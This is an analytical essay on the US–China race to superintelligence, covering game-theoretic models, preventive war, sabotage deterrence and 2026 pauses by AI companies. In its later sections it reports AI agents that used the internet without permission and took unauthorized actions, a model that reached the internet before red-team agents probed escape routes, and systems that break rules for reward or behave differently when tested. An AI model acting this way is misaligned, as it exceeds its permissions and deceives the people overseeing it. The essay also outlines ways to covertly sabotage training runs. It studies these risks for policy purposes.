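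The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same for the first state and the second, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Doubling the loss from the catastrophe to 200 widens the suicide region, which then runs from 5 to 45, without restraining either state. Tan concludes that greater danger will not deter a race already under way, and that smaller disasters would fail as warnings.

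In the two-state game, this argument amounts to setting p equal to q, so the threshold for joining a race, (p − q)C, is zero however large C is. But a second racer probably adds danger, since the leader has less time for testing when someone is close behind. With V at 10 and only two percentage points of added danger, joining the race stops being worthwhile once C, the loss from a catastrophe, exceeds 500. The prospect of a large enough catastrophe can therefore deter a race if leaders believe that their own racing adds to the risk.

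Tan's result also requires second place to be worth almost nothing. This is doubtful for a nuclear-armed state that is six months behind, because it could still deter an attack and would still have an economy. Tan shows that sharing enough of the prize with the loser would eliminate the suicide region. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the gains of the race, that would speed up safety research until the region disappeared.

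Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible because, in a trust game, either restraint or racing can last once both sides have adopted it.

### How well do the games fit real states?

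These models treat each state as a single player, but several American companies are racing one another as well as China. The American government can't hold back unless it can restrain them. A company may also weigh the danger differently from a government. If it counts only a tenth of the harm as its own, C falls from 100 to 10, and the company faces a prisoner's dilemma even though the country faces a trust game.

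The two-player games also leave out other developers. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people or groups who dismissed safety concerns. If each of five developers independently has a 20% chance of being reckless enough to race, the chance that at least one is reckless enough is about 67%.

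Assuming that the race has a single finish line may overstate the value of winning. If the advantage comes in a series of steps, each step is worth less, and a rival that falls behind at one can respond before the next.

Nobody knows V either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lead would be decisive and worth 80, and that otherwise it would be worth 2. V then averages about 10, which makes the race a trust game if q is 15% and p is 20%. If the chance of a decisive lead rises above one in six, V passes 15 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Specialists disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely, so nobody can tell whether the real chance is above or below such a threshold.

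The two countries may also value winning differently. If victory is worth 20 to the United States and 10 to China, with q still at 15% and p at 20%, the United States would prefer to race even if China held back, while China would race only if the United States did. If they choose at the same time, both race and each gets a payoff of −20. A belief in a decisive lead can therefore start a race even if only one government holds it.

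The United States would do better to hold back if it knew that China could see what it was doing and respond quickly. It could not race alone for long, so its choice would be between both countries racing (−20) and both holding back (0).

### How repetition changes the game

States that expect to meet again have another reason for restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that races against a restrained rival gains 5 in that round. If the rival responds by racing in every later round, the country loses 10 each time. This threat is enough to keep both sides restrained if the chance of another round is always at least one third. If V is 30, the chance has to be at least 71%, because there is more to gain from racing first.

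A decisive lead also weakens this threat because a state that expects to win for good in one round has no reason to fear what its rival will do in the next. Repetition helps most if leads are temporary, and the record so far suggests they are.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, develop a more detailed model of two firms that can change speed at any time. They think it might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

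If the risk is low, it is stable for both firms to race permanently, but not for both to keep to the pace of safety research. If the risk is high, only the second outcome is stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, as in a trust game. In one example, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Racing on is worth 0.3448 to the leader, and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, so the leader races on. It would do better by slowing down if the rival were willing to slow down after catching up.

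The threat of a future race can keep both firms at a safe pace, but only if each learns soon enough that the other has sped up. A firm that can hide its newest model for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh found that, at intermediate levels of risk, firms stop holding back if detection takes longer than a certain time. AI companies already use some models internally before releasing them.

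The two economists reach a more pessimistic result in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops developing AI can never start again. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, provided the risk grows large enough relative to the profits from continuing. If they find out too slowly, neither gains by stopping first, and both may continue until a disaster happens.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can do harm at this level of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until the other has stopped.

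People may race for reasons that these calculations leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to the player's own risk, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices; early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also contributed. The experiment is modest evidence about states, because the risk fell only on the player who took it and heads of government may behave differently from volunteers.

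### How misjudged risk changes the game

Suppose the true risks are 15% if one country races and 20% if both do, which makes the situation a trust game. If both governments believe the risks are 5% and 10%, each thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. Each expects a result of −10, but the true expected result for each is −20.

In a trust game, one government that underestimates the danger is enough to start a race, because the other does best to race once its rival has started. Even two well-informed governments will race if each thinks it more than 50% likely that the other has underestimated the danger. Each government therefore has reason to make sure that its rival understands the risks too.

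Overestimating the danger can also leave a country worse off. If the true risks are 5% and 10%, a government that believes they are 15% and 20% may hold back because it expects its rival to do the same. If the rival races, the cautious country gets −15 instead of the −10 it would have got by racing.

Governments can misjudge their rivals as well as the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, though some worry remained until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would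 fail to build one.

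## If the lead is decisive, is the race too dangerous to run?

Some critics of racing argue that a decisive lead and a dangerous race always go together. If they are right, an advocate of racing who claims that the prize is bigger must also concede that the risk is bigger.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop this argument most fully in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they accept two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race, and ask what follows from them. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

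Superintelligence could give a state a decisive advantage only if it defeated nuclear deterrence and improved military capability too quickly for rivals' own projects to keep up. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state trying to win the race would have to get past war, then loss of control over the AI, then a dangerous concentration of power at home.

War could come before the project is finished. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent would see the project as a threat to its survival, so it would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories while an attack could still help. It might use hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

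Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China may not have realised what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, and the main reason for America to race disappears. The United States may keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity, construction and staff. Or China may think its own chances of winning are too good to risk a war, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for caution. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because China can keep pace by copying if its spies can get in, but keeping them out gives it more reason to attack.

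A project that survives could still lose control of its AI, and a system able to defeat every army would then be a mortal threat to its makers. Losing control is also more likely when progress is extremely fast, because safeguards that work on one generation of AI may fail on the next, and researchers have little time to invent new ones.

If the makers do keep control of the AI, they gain power over their own country as well as its rivals. A coup would be far easier for the company, project leader or security officials in charge, so an American victory could end American democracy. A race adds to this danger because the project would move quickly and secretly, and the public would have no say in how the AI was used.

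These risks add up even when each looks acceptable. A state with an 80% chance of avoiding each danger would have only a 51% chance of avoiding all three, even if it were certain to finish first.

### Which step needs the strongest assumptions?

The argument about control needs the fewest extra assumptions. Faster progress leaves less time for testing in any country. But this doesn't establish how likely a loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

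There is better evidence that competition weakens precautions. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He adds that in 2023 companies had sometimes held a model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically got only days or weeks with a new one. He accepts that part of the change came from testing becoming more practised.

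If a small group controls the AI, the danger at home follows almost directly from the premise that the lead is decisive. An army can already overpower civilians, but a coup needs many soldiers to obey illegal orders. AI that replaced the soldiers would remove that protection. A government might restore it by dividing control among several institutions, or by building AI that refuses unlawful orders. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave time for this. An advocate of racing could accept the danger and still prefer rule by a few unaccountable Americans to rule by the Chinese Communist Party.

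The argument about war needs the strongest assumptions. The rival's leaders have to expect an intelligence explosion, believe that it will be decisive, locate the project, be able to destroy enough of it, and expect to avoid a nuclear war. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of holding, there would be only a 17% chance that all five held.

The arguments about war and control are also in tension. A rival needs warning before it can attack, but AI is hardest to control when progress is too fast to give much warning. Both dangers can be high only if the rival acts on a forecast, perhaps while the leader is still building its data centres. The rival's government would then be risking war over a prediction, because it could see the buildings but could not easily tell what they were for.

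### Would a rival attack first?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power expects to decline steeply and attacks while it is still strong. In his account, Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growth.

China could reason in a similar way, although it doesn't fit the standard case because it is not the dominant military power. Its nuclear missiles protect it today. If its leaders came to believe that American AI would make those missiles useless within a year, they might prefer a dangerous confrontation now to helplessness later.

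Governments have also held back from preventive attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, although neither had nuclear weapons at the time. Attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be far more dangerous.

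In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for a preventive war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

This reverses the roles in Schmidt's story, where the follower bombs the leader. One plausible explanation is that a state with AGI knows how valuable AGI is and may have new ways to attack, whereas a state without it would be acting on a guess. A short lead would make the leader more tempted to attack, because if the follower is six months behind, the monopoly lasts only six months unless the leader acts to prolong it.

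Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion would give a rival a much stronger motive.

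Disbelief is probably the least durable of these protections. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, predicts that China will be able to follow technical developments inside American projects. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. They could change their minds quickly if the models kept improving.

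Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from a revised version of the RAND paper that the race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI" (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). Warning governments about the technology helps them prepare, but it could also persuade them to attack. Public claims that losing the race would mean losing everything carry the same risk, because foreign governments hear them too.

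An attacker might avoid the American mainland. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Taiwan is much more exposed, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

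Destroying or blockading Taiwan's factories would stop new chips from reaching American companies, but the chips already in their data centres would keep running. If the United States were six months from superintelligence, an attack might come too late to prevent that. The factories are therefore a more useful target in the years when both countries are still building up their computing power. China would also lose any chips it still got from Taiwan, and it could end up at war with the United States.

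### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors think the threat of attack could prevent a race. Their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each state refrains from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt.

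A rival has a reason to interfere whether or not the project would work. If the builders lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, they can dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe responses:

- Spying on a developer's staff, buildings and internal messages.
- Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or quietly make a training run go wrong.
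- Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants.
- Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They think sabotage would usually succeed long before anyone fired a missile. Training runs already fail in unpredictable ways, so a developer might not know that an enemy had interfered. They base this idea on Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme.

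They think defending a project would be harder. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could sabotage it during those extra years, and spies or hackers could still get in afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this situation already exists, but that governments have to keep it stable. They want governments to explain which actions would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. A state could also let its rivals inspect its projects, so that those rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake. The authors suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a site without revealing its secrets, though they admit this is speculative.

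Under nuclear deterrence, a country can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM, it has to sabotage a rival's project before the project is finished. Faster progress leaves less time to detect the project, decide what to do and act, so the threat of sabotage may be weakest when a short lead is worth the most.

### The objections to mutual sabotage

It is hard to say which AI project should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that runs without people, but companies are automating their research gradually. For example, no figure on Anthropic's index of research led by Claude marks an obvious point at which China should act. A rival may attack a harmless project if it sets its threshold for attacking low, or wait too long if it sets it high.

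A RAND researcher makes this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If the threat to strike isn't credible, it gives the leading country a reason to hurry and finish before its rival can act.

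But an attacker might not have to destroy everything. Six months of recent progress equals roughly a threefold increase in effective compute, so losing two thirds of its computing power might set a leader back by about six months. If the leader used 300 equal data centres, the attacker would have to disable 200 of them. That would still be an enormous operation, and copies of the leader's best model would survive. Secretly sabotaging one important training run might cause as much delay with far less risk of war, if the attacker could find the right one.

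But secret sabotage makes a poor deterrent. A developer that blames a failed training run on a programming error learns nothing about its rival's willingness to attack. To deter a rival, a state has to reveal some of its ability to sabotage, and the rival can then fix the weaknesses this exposes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a real advantage in MAIM, because it would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does. But they worry that if AI made projects much better at resisting hackers and saboteurs, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would make every dispute over AI more dangerous.

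Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate several of these objections. They propose that governments announce a ladder of responses to make limits clear, and combine more spying with inspections to improve intelligence. They want states to develop better cyberattacks so that missiles remain unnecessary. If a project proved too well protected, a rival could threaten something else the country values.

These replies are more convincing for a few large projects in known places than for work spread across many ordinary data centres. Inspections also need the kind of trust that a race destroys. Threats against other targets would make MAIM depend on the same fear of escalation that already restrains nuclear powers.

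*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, instead proposes reducing US vulnerability by making the country's AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster at whatever pace AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience would make an attack on American AI less tempting, but it would also weaken MAIM, which works only if each side can still disable the other's projects.

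### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues treat being overtaken, going to war and losing control as separate risks. Each could happen without the others, and two of them could happen even if superintelligence never gave any state a decisive advantage.

A country that starts a race risks being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and think American racing could provoke it to try. They note that the United States has not raced consistently, since it has allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

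War could also begin without a preventive attack. AI could speed up military decisions until leaders had little time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might let machines make launch decisions because it feared losing its weapons. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each government could overestimate its own strength. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had got into its command systems.

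Even a peaceful race with a clear winner could end in loss of control. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that already knowingly break rules to get a reward, and to systems that often recognise when they are being tested and sometimes act differently as a result. Today's systems are far from superintelligent, but these behaviours make it harder to tell from tests whether a more powerful system would be safe.

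A policy can reduce one risk while increasing another. Secrecy makes it harder for China to copy American work but leaves Chinese leaders unsure of American strength. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time but lets a determined rival catch up. Sharing safety research avoids most of these trade-offs because no country gains when its rival loses control of an AI. Rendall and colleagues compare such sharing to the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safety methods that also made AI more useful would be harder to share.

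Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the race and then negotiate from strength. For the plan to work, China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States developed superintelligence. Washington would then have to either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to care enough about safety to make it the purpose of the settlement, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

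### Could faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives the strongest argument that speed could reduce the risk of war. In her chapter of a volume written with colleagues, she argues that the main danger lies in the years before AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. They may prepare for the worst and blunder into a conflict that neither side wanted. She points to 1945–62, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under similar uncertainty.

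Kreps expects AGI to help once it arrives, because governments could use it to predict how an opponent would react to sanctions, a blockade or a troop movement. Even rivals might agree on the likely consequences of a move, which would give their diplomats a common starting point.

How much time a faster pace would save depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumes 15 to 30 years. If each year of uncertainty carried a 2% risk of war, the total risk over 20 years would be 33%, and halving the wait would cut it to 18%. Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If only two years of uncertainty remained, halving the wait would cut the risk from 4% to 2%, and even a small increase in the risk of losing control could cancel that benefit.

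In defending the race, Kreps also assumes that governments and rival companies can see test results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress. She admits that openness could put a state at a disadvantage if its rival stayed secretive, and that China might choose secrecy. AI forecasts could also mislead governments that trusted them too much. To address these problems, she proposes tracking computing power, auditing hardware and agreeing in advance on how to handle AI errors.

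Her argument doesn't support racing for a decisive lead. If AGI would let one state disarm the other, knowing that the rival was close would be alarming, and greater certainty might encourage an attack. Speed is more likely to calm relations if AGI leaves both countries able to defend themselves, but then a lead of months isn't decisive.

Advocates of racing instead reply that these dangers are real but a rival's victory would be worse. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a bid for monopoly, compare this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear it could lead officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton held during the Manhattan Project that it would be better to accept a Nazi victory than to run more than a three-in-a-million risk that the bomb would end humanity.

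A stronger version of the reply is that if China will build superintelligence anyway, American restraint only changes which country risks losing control, and the Chinese project might be less careful.

### What each side has to believe

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks China is 20% likely to build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence, because holding back carries twice the risk.

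Small changes can reverse that choice. If racing also brings a 10% chance of an equally disastrous war, its risk rises to 19%, almost as high as the risk of restraint. If American restraint made China more cautious and cut China's chance of building superintelligence to 5%, holding back would be much safer. If racing adds no risk of war and the Chinese project also has a 10% risk of losing control, racing is better only if Chinese dominance would be at least 44% as bad as a loss of control.

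Anyone who favours racing therefore has to believe that China is likely to go ahead whatever the United States does, and that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as the catastrophes a race might cause. They also have to believe that the United States can probably avoid a war, keep control of the AI and stop its owners from seizing power at home.

A high enough risk of losing control would make the race too dangerous even without the risk of war or a coup. But critics also have to believe that American restraint would reduce the total danger. This is plausible if China would rather not race or if an agreement could stop it, but much less plausible if China is already committed to building superintelligence and nobody can stop it.

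## Does being ahead give a developer time to be careful?

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead argue that a lead makes AI safer. A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend three months testing a model and still finish first, while one that is two weeks ahead loses first place if it stops for three weeks. On this view, only a close race is dangerous. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, since a larger lead lets its leader take more precautions.

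A lead only makes caution possible. The developer also has to choose to use the time for safety work, and the lead has to be long enough to do that work.

### Anthropic's plan for a lead of one to two years

Anthropic made the fullest case for such a lead in *2028*, its policy paper of May 2026. Anthropic expects AI that transforms the economy to arrive by 2028, and the paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match an American model from 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by deploying them faster.

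Anthropic thinks a close race would make Americans less careful, because developers with a rival just behind them would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also doubts that Chinese developers would take as much care. By 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. CAISI, the American testing institute, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by customers and are weak evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of a much more powerful system.

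To build the lead, Anthropic wants the US government to spend more on catching chip smugglers, stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment. It also wants Congress to make clear that unauthorised distillation is illegal, and wants American companies to share information about attempts at it. The two sets of measures would reinforce each other, because distilling a model well takes a fair amount of computing power.

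Anthropic supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when America is far ahead in AI, because the United States would then have more influence over China. It gives no example of a rival that became more cooperative as it fell behind. The American nuclear monopoly is not an encouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during that period.

Anthropic would profit from these measures. They would restrict its Chinese competitors, protect its models from copying and promote American AI abroad. None of them would restrict American developers. The company has a strong reason to find the argument convincing, though that doesn't make it wrong.

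A lead of that size looks possible in theory. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American work at all. Following includes distillation, stealing secrets, and buying training data cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price for it. The figure builds on the Institute for Progress's estimate of how much distillation helps.

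In November 2026, the US government began to require licences for supplying chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the rule would add about six months to the lead, if the government enforces it. If both estimates are right and both routes close completely, the lead would grow to 19 or 20 months. Complete closure is unlikely. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them.

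### Is the time long enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, puts the risk that AI systems seize power from people at about 20% even if Anthropic is three months ahead of everyone else, which he considers an optimistic case for the company. Without assuming such a lead, he puts the risk at about 40%. He thinks a lead of two or three years would make it substantially lower if the leader spent the time well on safety, but he doesn't expect that to happen. These estimates are his own judgement and don't come from a formal model, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, appears to think the risk is much lower.

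Greenblatt also describes how a country with more chips than its rival could use only as much computing power as the rival does to make AI more capable, and use the rest for safety research. A country with ten times as much computing power would have nine tenths of it left for safety. But he warns that once AI does most of the research, progress could be so fast that even a five- or tenfold cut would not delay dangerous AI by much. He also thinks the companies' security is too weak to stop the most capable thieves from stealing the leader's model.

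The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the necessary work would take much longer than any lead America has. Its response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress. If that is right, even the 24 months at the top of Anthropic's range would be too short. If a year of intensive work by AI systems and people is enough, Anthropic's plan is much more promising, but someone would have to check the safety research that the AI produces.

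A leader can slow down for longer than its lead might suggest, because a follower that copies also slows down. In the earlier example of a follower that closes a tenth of the gap each month, the lead settled at 4.3 months. If that leader slows from one doubling every four months to one every five, the lead shrinks to 2.9 months and stays there. It disappears only if the leader slows to the follower's own pace of one doubling every seven months. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about five and a half months.

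ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion about American regulation. It expects that limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. If companies instead kept developing at full speed but held new models back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might not shrink at all. The delay would give testers more time before public release, but it wouldn't protect against an accident inside the company, where the model would already be running.

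### Would the leader spend its lead on caution?

In Anthropic's preferred version of 2028, the American lead is still growing and American companies are releasing models that improve as sharply as Mythos Preview did. That means nobody is using the lead to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI, but its paper doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

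There is some evidence that AI companies use their strengths to go faster. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR's researchers, who had access to the company's internal data and staff, attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

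Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts part of this objection. He writes that a leading company has more influence over how careful its rivals are, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He calls the influence a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

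A government could also keep putting off using its lead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington told her they wanted to be further ahead so that they could feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Tests have consistently shown China months behind, yet Americans keep describing it as catching up. If the required lead grows whenever people feel anxious about China, no measured lead will be large enough.

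China would also respond. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. It might spend more on its own AI or try to sabotage American projects. Greenblatt makes the related criticism that talk of democracies using AI to overpower authoritarian states encourages those states to race harder and makes a deal less likely.

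The chip controls have already prompted a mild response. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese labs to rely more on domestic chips.

American rivals are a more immediate problem. According to WPXI, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and seldom more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese company. If it stops for three months, the American rival overtakes it, even though both are still well ahead of China. The company can use only two of its nine months without losing first place. To use the rest, the American companies would have to slow down together, through an agreement or a law.

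### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will hold back a dangerous model. Under the new version, the company said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. American companies are so close to one another in AI that this condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time.

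Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work later that year, with close competitors behind or beside them.

| Company | What it held back | Began | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | August | Resumed after two weeks |
| Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | August | Ended after several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
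| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Missed its planned October date |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | Postponed to January or later |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | By 30 November | On hold until it gets better at detecting misuse |

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning after AI agents used the internet without permission during tests, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules.

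OpenAI's second pause began after a research model got limited access to the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its test environments, fixed the weaknesses the agents found and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

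Anthropic's delay to pretraining is different because no incident caused it. The company is using the time to protect the next model from theft and improve its behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others are following. The company has also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training it.

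These decisions count against the strongest version of the claim, that developers in a close race cannot be cautious. Anthropic went ahead with its pause even though its stock market filing in October had warned that pauses could leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Google did not wait for Anthropic and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

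But the delays have been short and have probably slowed progress only slightly. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. One reason is that other research continues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments will make up for some of the lost time. The 14-day rule would cause a longer delay. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the model predicts that AI would become able to do all AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later, than it otherwise would.

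Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The blog is sceptical but accepts that the company postponed something, since a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

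Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is the best example of a company using a lead to be cautious. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic waited about four months when it was clearly ahead, compared with at least six weeks in November. This fits the claim that a larger lead allows more caution, but the cases aren't closely comparable because Anthropic withheld a finished model in the first and delayed training a new one in the second.

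### What do safety rules cost?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much safety rules would shorten the American lead. He starts from the premise that America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. The laws he considers, such as California's SB 53, require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for the most dangerous abilities, report serious results and protect whistleblowers.

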